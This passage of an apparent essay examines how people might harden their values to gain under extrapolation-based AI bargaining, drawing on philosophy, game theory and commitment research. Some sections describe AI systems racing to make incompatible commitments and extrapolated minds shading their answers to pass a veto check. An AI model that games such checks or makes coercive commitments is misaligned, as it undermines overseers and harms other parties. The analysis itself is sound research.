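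The AI would extrapolate each person in three directions, and Arbital gives examples of each. More knowledge corrects wants that rest on factual mistakes. A friend who asks for orange juice, not knowing there is none, would presumably be glad of the lemonade in the refrigerator. More argument can change what people want even when they have the facts right. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. More self-understanding can expose a hidden motive. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing they do it out of goodness, would change their mind after seeing a printout of their emotions that showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

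### The bluff

A plain bluff has no effect on extrapolation, which starts from what is in Ada's mind. Facts and arguments would not give her a minimum she never had, so she gets 50 parcels under the Nash solution.

But people often come to believe their own bluffs. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007) describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly reach moral conclusions by emotional intuition and then reason like lawyers defending a client, usually sure that their reasoning is sound. After ten years of calling 60 parcels an insult, Ada may think she believes it. Self-understanding would help most here, because it would show her how relieved she would be to get 50. Half-believed bluffs like hers are probably more common than fully conscious ones.

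Bluffing could return if the AI simulated a negotiation in which an extrapolated Ada spoke for herself. More knowledge and faster thinking would make her a better liar, so the designers would still have to show the other delegates her real values.

### The vow

An AI that considered only how much Ada likes each outcome could ignore her vow and give her 50 parcels. But Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes extrapolating a person's "current decision-making process", which arguably includes their policies as well as their tastes. If it does, the AI would have to work out whether a wiser Ada would keep her vow.

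With more knowledge, she would know whether the vow works. She would have every reason to drop it if Ben would walk away from an offer of 20 parcels, and more reason to keep it if he would give in.

Greater self-understanding would do little to undo Ada's vow. The shoe campaigner changed their mind after learning of their own bitterness, but Ada has known all along that she made the vow to get more land. Arbital also counts greater self-control as part of this direction of extrapolation, and that could strengthen the vow, because the extrapolated Ada would be less likely to lose her nerve at the last moment than the real Ada, who might.

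Whether the value survives therefore depends mostly on what further argument would do to it, and philosophers disagree about the arguments. Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, isolates the problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have been paid or not, so you will have no reason to drink, and since you know that tonight, it seems impossible to form the intention. The rules forbid outside incentives, such as a bet with a friend that you will drink it. The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests that the intuitive solution is to promise yourself you will drink it, hoping that the promise gives you a new reason to do so. If promises to oneself do give reasons, the wiser Ada has a reason to refuse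 50 parcels, but if they don't, she may abandon her vow as soon as she thinks it through.

The philosopher Michael Bratman asks in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) whether planners would still accept the norm of sticking to their plans after reflecting on it. He defends a modest form of the norm because some stability is part of governing one's own life over time. Such a norm might keep someone to a plan when the alternatives are about equally good, but it probably wouldn't make Ada turn down 50 parcels and end up with none.

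### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Updateless reasoning would give Ada a stronger reason to keep her vow. Most people ask which act would turn out best given their current situation. An updateless reasoner asks which policy would have been best to adopt before learning anything about the situation, then follows it even when doing so turns out badly. Wei Dai, who invented the villain with a trillion copies, proposed a formal version called updateless decision theory in 2009.

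A standard illustration of updateless reasoning involves a coin toss and a predictor who is always right. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for your $100. If you consider only your present situation, you should refuse, because you would get nothing in return. But before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950 on average, so an updateless reasoner pays.

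Now suppose Ada and Ben can each be firm about getting 80 parcels or be flexible. Two flexible people get 50 each, a firm person gets 80 and leaves a flexible one 20, and two firm people get nothing. If the chance that Ben is firm is p, Ada gets 80(1 − p) parcels on average by being firm and 50(1 − p) + 20p by being flexible. Being firm is better for her whenever p is below 60 percent. If p is 10 percent, she averages 72 parcels by being firm and 47 by being flexible.

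Suppose the AI then tells Ada that Ben is firm. By ordinary reasoning, she should take the 20 parcels he leaves her. An updateless Ada refuses and gets nothing, because the policy that loses her 20 parcels here also gets her 80 when Ben is flexible. Learning more would have ended an ordinary vow, but it doesn't change her policy.

This reasoning applies even if Ada never made a vow during her life. An extrapolated mind that can consider every argument will consider this one too, so extrapolation could create commitments as well as dissolve them. Someone who had never heard of value bargaining might have an extrapolated self who bargains hard.

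But nobody has settled whether an ideal reasoner would be updateless. The calculation above also treats Ben's chance of being firm as fixed. If Ben is equally thoughtful, he may adopt a policy of refusing anything below 50 because he expects Ada to reason this way, and firmness would then lose its advantage.

### Deleting the strategic thought

Arbital discusses a related problem in its version of CEV with a veto. In its example, 90 percent of people are selfish enough, even after extrapolation, to want a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors could reject this result. But the selfish majority's extrapolated selves know everything the AI knows, including that somebody will check what they want, so they might tone down their wishes just enough to pass. The contributors would then be judging a calculated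 answer instead of what the majority really wanted.

In Arbital's proposal, the AI deletes any such worry so that the check has no updateless influence on the extrapolation. Contributors might also reject a tolerable result because they expect to like the fallback plan better, so the AI deletes that thought too, and they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates people again for the fallback plan, and again deletes their strategic thoughts about passing.

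Designers could try something similar for bargaining by deleting any thought that holding firm will make other people concede. This would probably work on the Ada who made a vow, because without that thought she has no reason to refuse 50 parcels. Nobody seems to have proposed this deletion for bargaining, so we can only infer how well it would work.

One difficulty is that the check is a single event, while thoughts about how others will respond occur throughout ordinary morality. People refuse to pay blackmailers partly because paying encourages blackmail. If the AI deleted that thought from Ben and then simulated a negotiation, he would be easy to exploit. The deletion is safer if the AI uses it only to find out how much each person values each outcome and then computes a settlement by formula, because nobody then needs to defend themselves.

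The deletion also conflicts with the aim of letting people know more. Even without the deleted knowledge, an extrapolated mind could work out from general principles that someone might use its answers in a negotiation. The AI would have to delete this conclusion each time it reappeared, and the result would be less and less like what Ada would think if she knew everything.

Deleting strategic thoughts has no effect on converted Ada, because she thinks 60 parcels are worthless and would think so even if Ben didn't exist. So if people expected the AI to delete such thoughts, those who wanted an advantage would have more reason to change their values and less reason to make vows.

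### The convert

How extrapolation affects converted Ada depends partly on why she now thinks 60 parcels are worthless. She may believe wolves die out in a forest that small. If she is wrong, more knowledge removes her minimum, and if she is right, her minimum is as sound as any other preference about wolves. But if she simply has a strong feeling about the number 60, no fact can contradict it. Arguments might still weaken it, since it is hard to explain why a sixty-first parcel should matter so much more than the sixtieth.

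She would also learn, or remember, that she adopted the value to win land, but whether that matters depends on her. Yudkowsky discounts Fred's decision to kill Steve because Fred himself wishes to stop hating people, and the AI predicts that this wish will grow stronger over the years.

The history matters in this example because Fred himself objects to acting from hatred. If Ada has no objection to choosing values for gain, learning how she acquired hers needn't change them. Counting only the desires that people want counted wouldn't help either, because Ada, once converted, would want her new desire counted.

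Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds two weaknesses in this kind of test. First, people usually assume that a wish about one's desires should override the desire itself. If a woman wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't, her idealized self is supposed to lose the cruel desire. Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority when both are just things she wants. Second, a person's approval of how they got their values is nearly worthless as evidence. If someone brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you would probably approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips. Ada would approve of her conversion for the same reason.

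Some philosophers think that the history of a desire matters whether or not the person minds that history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called such wants adaptive preferences, because they adjust to what is available, and he doubted that a society should simply satisfy them. Ada instead deliberately raised her wants so that she could get more. Elster objected to wants changing without the person noticing, and he thought better of people who deliberately shape their own desires.

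Theories of autonomy support a similar conclusion. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to how it was forming, as long as they were thinking clearly and not deceiving themselves. Ada paid close attention and was eager for the change. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann became devoted to her work over many years, while Beth was easygoing until brainwashers working for her dean gave her Ann's values overnight. Mele argues that Beth's new values are not really hers, even though her mind is now similar to Ann's. But his account makes an exception for people who arrange the process themselves, so even if Ada had hired brainwashers, her new values would be her own.

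So under theories on which a value's history matters, Ada's value would probably be less objectionable than that of a child she had raised to be uncompromising, who might well have resisted the upbringing if they had known the reason for it. These theories protect people from values that others impose on them, so they would not protect Ben from a value that Ada imposed on herself. That would take a rule that excludes values because of why people adopted them, whatever those people would want on reflection.

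Ada can gain from converting even if her new value is unlikely to survive extrapolation. If extrapolation removes it, the AI goes by her original values and gives her 50 parcels, as it would have done anyway. If the new value has a 10 percent chance of surviving, she can expect 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80, or 53 parcels. Imperfect extrapolation therefore reduces the reward for conversion without creating a penalty. Ada would mainly lose the years she spent as a fanatic.

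### Whether extreme values survive full information

Ada's minimum is fairly mild, and extrapolation might be more likely to undo cruel or fanatical values. Many philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Harsanyi and Peter Railton, have defined a person's good as what they would want if they were well informed and rational. In one common version, ideal-advisor theory, your good is what a perfectly informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue. CEV is meant to help an AI find out what people value, not to define value, but using it requires answering some of the same questions.

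Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) gives the most concrete account of how information could remove a desire. In a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He expected this to weaken desires that people had learned by mistake or that childhood deprivation had exaggerated. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit them in childhood might lose the fear by often picturing how most dogs behave, and a hatred learned from false stories about a group could fade in the same way.

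But Brandt accepted that some desires might survive the process, and he counted any surviving desire as rational, however odd. A different problem, which Gibbard raised in an earlier book, is that vivid facts can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who kept picturing their companions' digestion might never want to eat in company again.

One reader of Cederborg's post on the parliamentary version of CEV guessed that no human's extrapolated volition would be fanatical, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused and wouldn't endorse it on reflection. Another commenter questioned whether extrapolation would preserve the view of Cederborg's Bob, who would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished. The commenter argued that heretics already go unpunished, so the AI wouldn't introduce what Bob objects to, that Bob tolerates ordinary trade that benefits heretics,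 and that "heretic" might have no meaning to people who knew the truth about the universe. Even so, the commenter gave only a 20 percent chance that such beliefs would not survive extrapolation.

Cederborg replied that Bob's position is simpler than that. Bob feels that a powerful AI that lets heretics go unpunished is unethical, just as most people think that a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does later. He does not weigh punishment against other goods or derive his view from a theory, so there is no step in his reasoning for an argument to refute. Cederborg added that each part of Bob's outlook is common. Many people think that some failures to act are unforgivable, that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that it matters a great deal who controls the world's future.

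Gibbard gives a more general reason to expect that some extreme values would survive extrapolation. On his view, a judgment about what one ought to do is something like a plan, and a judgment that an act is wrong is roughly a plan to feel guilty for doing it and to resent others who do it. Two people could therefore agree on every scientific fact, make no mistakes in logic, and still disagree about morality. In a 1999 article, Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and whose beliefs and aims fit together perfectly. Learning more facts would only help this Caligula hurt people more effectively.

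Sharon Street, another philosopher, calls imaginary people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". She discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Most readers find him irrational, but Street argues that he seems less so once we imagine him in detail. In her version, the man, Indy, is built to become detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a monk might while walking on hot coals.

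In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell replies that Indy isn't a real example of such indifference, because his pain doesn't hurt him on Tuesdays in the way it does on other days. To test this, he supposes that a machine will give Indy his choice of intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps while making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he still seems irrational.

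Even if Chappell is right, an AI that extrapolated the man's values might leave his indifference alone. Chappell's judgment rests on intuition, and the man already knows what the pain will feel like and which day it will come. An AI could correct him only by using a standard of reasonable wants that he doesn't share. The designers would then be choosing some of his values for him, which CEV is meant to avoid. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. Whoever favors compassion is using their own judgment, and Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to use people's own wish to be better.

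Coherent eccentrics show that cruelty could survive full information, but not that it would survive in many real people. People who enjoy cruelty usually have other attachments that conflict with it, such as friendships or a belief that they are fair, so making them more consistent would often weaken the cruelty. On the other hand, Gibbard reports Haidt's view that reasoning works best when people have plenty of time and ability, want to be accurate, and have no earlier judgment or loyalty to defend. Extrapolation would provide the time and ability, but unless it also changed what people wanted to defend, it might only make zealots better at defending the views they already hold.

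Some people would also object to extrapolation itself. Carlsmith notes that a person might prefer a form of reflection that fixed certain beliefs early and never exposed them to more information. Many creeds forbid doubt, so a believer might not want the AI to work out what they would think after centuries of open-minded study. Gibbard holds, according to a review of *Reconciling Our Aims*, the book version of his lectures, that deciding which conditions are ideal for planning is itself part of deciding how to plan. A believer and a sceptic could therefore disagree about whether hearing every objection makes a person wiser or only leads them astray. Someone who wanted a strategic value to survive extrapolation might adopt a dislike of doubt along with it.

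### More than one ideal self

All of this assumes that extrapolation gives one answer for each person. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information might give many. A person's outlook changes over time, so the ideal version of Ada at 30 may disagree with the ideal version of her at 60. Some lives can also be judged only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. If Ada had spent her life alone in a forest, she would see towns differently than if she had spent it among friends on a busy street. Even if she lived one life, forgot it, lived the other and then remembered both, the shock might leave her unable to compare them.

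Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on the kind of person they are, so there may be no single point of view from which Ada could take in everything. A being that could might be so unlike Ada that she would have no reason to accept its advice. Carlsmith pictures his own ideal self as a galaxy-sized mind that wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him. He would be tempted to choose a field of happy puppies instead. He also worries that the values a person ends up with might depend on the order in which they learned things or read certain books.

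Some of these doubts suggest that extrapolation could make people harder to satisfy. Sobel thought that an ideal self used to a near-perfect life might consider the ordinary person's life not worth living. By the same reasoning, an extrapolated Ada who had experienced endless wilderness might find 60 parcels worthless even if the real Ada had never had a minimum. To avoid such contempt, one reader of the Arbital page suggested giving the ideal self only the knowledge and skills that the real person could have gained with enough time and resources.

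The AI could also extrapolate Ada from several points in her life and along different paths, then let the resulting versions vote and trade as a parliament. A simpler method would be to put each version's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. Suppose some versions think 60 parcels or fewer are worthless, and the rest value every parcel equally. Under the Nash solution with certain outcomes, Ada still gets 50 parcels if fewer than a third of her versions have this minimum. Her share jumps to 67 just above a third, then rises to 71 if half of them have it and 80 if they all do.

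This would weaken late conversions. Suppose the AI drew its starting points evenly from Ada's adult life, from 20 to 60. If she had converted at 50, only a quarter of them would come after the change, and she would gain nothing even if her value survived extrapolation from all of those. If she had converted at 40, half would come after it and she would get 71. If the AI used a parliament instead of an average, the versions of Ada with high minimums might win more than their numbers justified, because they would bargain more stubbornly.

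Yudkowsky expected some of this variation, which he calls spread. If there was too much of it, he wanted a young AI to stop or consult its programmers rather than guess. He also allowed that several starting definitions of extrapolation might each be endorsed by its own result, even though the results differed. He was willing to accept this if all of them produced a good place to live. Ada and Ben would care much more about the choice. If one acceptable definition removes Ada's minimum and gives her 50 parcels, while another keeps it and gives her 80, each landowner has a reason to lobby for a different definition.

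### Whose hostility is left

Extrapolation is likely to remove many extreme values, but perhaps not the ones that matter most in bargaining. Cederborg pointed out that in the parliamentary version of CEV, the people with the strongest and most stable hostility have the most leverage. Removing confused or half-hearted hostility does not reduce their leverage.

Whether enough people would still hold the extreme value after extrapolation depends on how many held it to start with. If 5 percent of people wanted a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and extrapolation removed that desire in four out of five of them, the remaining 1 percent of the population would still be above Yudkowsky's threshold. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, extrapolation would have to remove the desire in more than 98 percent of them to bring the rest below the threshold.

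This selection would also affect people who adopted hostile values on purpose. Someone who came to hate their neighbours by believing false rumours would lose the hatred once they knew the truth, but someone who came to feel, without any argument, that certain people must suffer would be more likely to keep the feeling. People who want leverage and expect extrapolation therefore have a reason to cultivate values that depend on nothing else, rather than values that depend on claims about the world.

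## What happens when many people harden their values at once

If Ada can work out that a stubborn value may survive extrapolation and win her land, so can Ben. In the simplest case, they harden their values by coming to see any share below some minimum as worthless. How much a person gains this way depends on how many others do it.

### A dilemma or a game of chicken

Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 parcels under the Nash solution, without lotteries, and each can either stay moderate or adopt a minimum of 40. If only Ada hardens, she gets 70 parcels and Ben gets 30. If both harden, the minimums offset each other and each is due 50 again. But if two hardened sides fail to agree one time in five, perhaps because the land sometimes turns out to be smaller than they expected, each can expect only 40 on average. The table compares this with a minimum of 60, which two people can't both get.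 Its entries list Ada's parcels first, then Ben's, counted by their original values.

| | Minimum of 40 | Minimum of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hardens | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Only Ada hardens | 70 and 30 | 80 and 20 |
| Only Ben hardens | 30 and 70 | 20 and 80 |
| Both harden | 40 and 40 | 0 and 0 |

With a minimum of 40, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Ada does better by hardening no matter what Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so both harden and each gets 40 parcels instead of 50. With a minimum of 60, the game is Chicken, because hardening helps only if the other side stays moderate. Hardening is worth the risk if the chance that the other side has hardened is below 60 percent, as with the firm and flexible bargainers earlier. If each hardens with exactly that probability, the talks fail 36 percent of the time and each averages 32 parcels.

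In general, if each side can harden its values by adopting a minimum of m parcels, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance that two hardened sides fail to agree is above zero but below m percent. If that chance is above m percent, the game is Chicken.

A prisoner's dilemma can also turn into Chicken, because Ada and Ben can each gain by raising their minimum above 40. If Ben's minimum is 40, Ada gains half a parcel for each parcel she adds to hers, until the two minimums add up to 100. If both reach 49, they still split the land equally, but they would have no deal if there were three fewer parcels to divide.

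The temptation to harden one's values is stronger when more people are bargaining. If ten people share 100 parcels and one adopts a minimum of 5, she gets 14.5 and the others get 9.5 each. She keeps nine-tenths of what she adds to her minimum, compared with half when she bargained only with Ben, and each of the others loses only half a parcel, which gives them little reason to resist. If all ten adopt a minimum of 5, they get 10 each again, but if all ten adopt a minimum of 11, nobody gets anything because the minimums add up to more than 100 parcels.

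Lotteries would remove these gains, as they did when only Ada had a minimum.

### Committing without knowing what others have done

Economists have mostly studied this problem with commitments instead of values. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes an imaginary culture where a person who adds "cross my heart" to an offer can never go back on it. Whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by letter, and a promise binds as soon as it is signed, their letters may cross in the post and leave both bound to incompatible positions. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no letter can deter them from committing.

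Ada's new minimum affects her from the day she acquires it, but Ben may not find out about it until years later, by which time he has one too.

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalizes Schelling's idea. Both sides try to commit themselves, and each then learns privately how large a penalty it would face for backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), talks in this model may fail, and if a large penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. When the penalty is probably small, trying to commit carries little risk, so both sides are tempted to try.

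*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a similar 2008 result by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen. If both sides can commit only before the talks and can't be sure their attempts to commit will succeed, they may be unable to avoid making aggressive, incompatible commitments.

Suppose Ada and Ben can each try to commit to taking all 100 parcels, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one succeeds, that person gets everything. If neither does, they split the land evenly, and if both do, they get nothing. When q is one-half and Ben doesn't try, Ada expects 75 parcels if she tries and 50 if she doesn't. If Ben does try, she expects 37.5 by trying and 25 by not trying. So both try, each gets 37.5 parcels on average, and the talks fail a quarter of the time. For any q, when both try, each gets 50 × (1 − q²) parcels on average and the talks fail with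 probability q².

We can apply this to extrapolation by treating q as the chance that an adopted value survives it. Both sides would still have a reason to adopt values if the AI removed half of all adopted values, or even nine in ten. A quarter of the settlements would collapse in the first case, and only 1 percent in the second.

A commitment can also fail because it is too aggressive. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two sides who each state a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each side can stick to its demand or back down, with a penalty that rises with the amount it concedes. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 parcels in a single round, and the penalty is one parcel's worth of value for each parcel conceded. Ada demands 75 and Ben demands 60, so one of them would have to give up 35. If Ben backed down, he would get 25 parcels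 and a penalty of 35, so he would rather get nothing. If Ada backed down, she would get 40 parcels and a penalty of 35, so she gives in for a net gain of 5. Her demand left Ben so little that his commitment became stronger than hers.

Dutta also proves that bargainers reach agreement immediately if they know each other well enough to renegotiate whenever doing so would benefit both. As the penalty for backing down becomes extremely large, the outcome approaches a fixed split of the gains that depends on each side's patience and penalty. So rigid commitments don't have to end in disaster. But Dutta's bargainers can choose new demands after every failed round, which people who have hardened their values can't easily do.

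When many parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether hardened positions waste value. In the model of *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a certain amount, and these declarations bind with some probability. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of what they could have shared, and an efficient one exists only if the group is small enough and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A likely reason is that a majority can leave the most stubborn people out of the deal. This removes the reward for stubbornness but leaves minorities unprotected.

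People may commit less aggressively than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit in advance to a minimum, theory predicted they would insist on 10 euros, but they asked for about half. When both could commit at the same time, both stayed close to an equal split. In later rounds, pairs lost almost no money to failed deals in either version, although failures remained common when nobody could commit.

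This is encouraging, but dividing 12 euros has an obvious fair answer. A dispute over how people may treat animals may not, so people's commitments might collide more often. Chlaß and Miettinen also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders committed just as aggressively after learning what the proposer had committed to. If people ignore the risk of a collision, they won't be more careful when that risk is high.

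### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems could be drawn into a race to commit. He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their actions and not at how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat even if whoever made it created the danger on purpose. Each agent therefore wants the others to learn of its commitment before they make their own.

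What each agent knows when it commits matters more than the clock time. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each one benefits from committing early, when it knows least.

Even commitments intended to prevent bullying can conflict. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The earlier example of square-root Ada shows that a small disagreement is enough to cause a fight. The Nash solution gave her 33 of the 100 parcels and Ben 67, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave her 38. If her AI refuses anything below 38 and Ben's refuses anything below 67, they need 105 parcels. The two AIs would fight over the five missing parcels, and each would be convinced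 that the other was the bully.

People can't change their values overnight, so a race to adopt new ones would be slower. But Ada would still want to harden her values before she learned that Ben had hardened his, and she would want him to know that she had. Once she knew that he had a minimum of 60, she would have no reason, judging by her old values, to adopt a minimum herself.

Yudkowsky has replied that only foolish agents would let others win this way. If people refuse to give in to early commitments, nobody gains by making them. Suppose some people would rather get nothing than accept the 20 parcels that a hardened Ada leaves them, and everyone else gives in. If more than 37.5 percent of people refuse, she averages fewer than the 50 parcels she would have gotten by staying moderate. Kokotajlo agrees that this reverses the incentive. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational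 to handle such situations well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will.

But a hardliner can use the same argument. Ada may reason that if giving in to demands invites more demands, giving in to other people's refusals invites more refusals, and so resolve to hold out as well. A rule against rewarding stubbornness is also a commitment, and it can conflict with other commitments. Another participant in the debate, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that it has a good solution even in theory.

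*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats the problem more generally. It counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, so it covers strategic adoption. In the model, each of two AIs can first partly commit itself, think for longer, or close the channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments. The AIs then bargain using procedures they have already chosen, each of which can respond to the other. Closing the channel can protect an AI, because a rival has less reason to make an extreme commitment if the AI won't learn of it in time to be swayed. But the rival may close its own channel for the same reason.

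The model doesn't assume that the AIs reach an equilibrium. To do so, they would need accurate beliefs about each other, and each has a reason to avoid learning about the other. For example, Ada can instruct her procedure to demand more from anyone who looks at it before choosing their own, which gives Ben a reason not to look. Even very capable AIs might therefore make incompatible demands.

### Refusing just often enough

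Ben could refuse every unfair offer, which would remove Ada's incentive to demand too much, but he would get nothing whenever she did so anyway. Yudkowsky instead proposes refusing unfair offers at random, just often enough that Ada couldn't expect to gain by making them.

Suppose two people have $10 to split, one of them makes a demand, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the first person demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the demand is worth slightly less than $5 on average (6 × 5/6), and asking for $5 would have been better. For a demand of $7, the probability is just under 5/7, and so on. The table rounds these probabilities to 5/6, 5/7 and so on.

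| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

In practice, the responder accepts slightly less often than the table shows, and the reduction grows with the demand, so demanding more always leaves the demander slightly worse off. This holds whether or not the demander committed to the demand beforehand. The responder still gets something from most unfair offers, and nobody has to punish anyone out of anger.

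If Ada demanded 80 parcels under this rule, Ben would accept slightly less than five times in eight. She would average just under 50 parcels, so she would gain nothing by hardening. If she hardened anyway, Ben would average about 12.5 parcels instead of the 20 he would get by always giving in. The rule loses nothing if everyone expects it and stays moderate, but it loses a lot if many people have already hardened, by mistake or out of conviction, and can't change back. It also works only if a refusal hurts the person making the demand. For example, a citizen who refused to pay taxes one year in six wouldn't deter a government from collecting them.

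A more basic problem is how Ben decides what is fair. If he thinks the Nash solution is fair and calculates it from Ada's current values, then a hardened Ada's fair share is 80 parcels, and he would accept every time. The rule removes the reward for strategic adoption only if Ben bases his idea of a fair share on something that does not change when Ada changes her values, such as an equal division of the land or the values she used to have.

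People can also honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ada believes she deserves 60 parcels, while Ben believes they should get 50 each. If she proposes her split, he refuses one time in six. If he proposes his, she thinks he deserves only 40 and refuses one time in five. If each believed they deserved 80, they would refuse each other three times in four. They could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness whenever the other refused, but then either could shift the other's ideas by refusing more often.

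Yudkowsky's earlier version of the rule, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is deterministic. Suppose fair cooperation would give two players 12 points each and failure would give them 8. A player should turn down a deal that gives them 9 points and the other player 14, but could accept one that gives them 10 and the other 11, because the other player would also do worse than under the fair deal. The more one player concedes, the worse the other must do, so nobody gains by distorting their idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

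In a reply to Yudkowsky, Armstrong suggested that each person should get what the other thinks they deserve. In the dispute over 60 parcels, Ada would get 50, Ben would get 40, and 10 would go unused. Ben would do better than under random refusal, which would give him 33 on average, and Ada would do no worse. But this rule gives Ada no reason to make a fair claim. If she claimed that Ben deserved only 10 parcels, she would still get 50, and if she held a grudge against him, she would prefer that result. One commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, in which anyone who makes a skewed claim always loses at least a little by it.

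### Limiting the damage when demands collide

If none of this prevents incompatible demands, the parties might still make the consequences less severe. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that guarantee each of them an outcome at least as good as it would otherwise have gotten. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as it would have in the war.

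*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies whether self-interested parties would choose to bargain this way. In its model, each party submits a program that can read the other party's program. In one example, two people's AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each person has a favorite time, worth 3 to them and 1 to the other, and a third time is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its own user's favorite, there is no meeting and both users get 0.

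DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest wrapping each program in another one that can renegotiate. The new program works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result would be wasteful and the other side has agreed to the same improvement, such as the third time slot in this example, it switches to that improvement. Otherwise it does what the original program would have done. Neither side loses leverage by adding this, because its demands stay the same and renegotiation begins only if the two sides' demands conflict. The argument assumes that neither side punishes the other for being willing to renegotiate.

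The two sides might still disagree about which improvement to use. To deal with this, each program can accept a set of fallbacks, chosen in response to the other program's set, and then use one that both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, each side is willing to accept at least a certain minimum fallback, which gives each side what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the meeting example, this fallback gives each person 1 instead of 0.

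This guarantee prevents disasters, but it doesn't ensure a good settlement. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates this with two nations dividing a territory worth 100 units of value, where each would lose 50 in a war. The worst efficient outcome for either nation is that the other gets the whole territory, leaving it with 0. So the guarantee raises each nation's payoff in a collision from −50 to 0, which spares them the war but doesn't give either any territory. A nation might reject a more generous fallback because it could end up with that fallback when it would otherwise have won a better deal.

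The guarantee would do nothing for Ada and Ben's fenced-off land, because a breakdown already leaves each of them with 0. If Ada would also poison Ben's river after a breakdown, the guarantee would protect the river, but the land would stay fenced off.

Making collisions less harmful could also make people more willing to harden. Suppose Ada and Ben can each adopt a minimum of 60, and a collision leads to a conflict that leaves each of them with a loss equivalent to 50 parcels. Hardening is then worthwhile for Ada only if the chance that Ben has hardened is below 30 percent. If a safe Pareto improvement removes that loss, the threshold rises to 60 percent. If each of them hardens with a probability equal to the threshold, the improvement raises the chance of a collision from 9 to 36 percent and lowers each side's average from 41 parcels to 32.

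The proposal protects against this by letting a side agree to use the fallback only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made without one. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to check this, but nobody could check whether Ben would have raised his minimum 20 years earlier if there had been no fallback.

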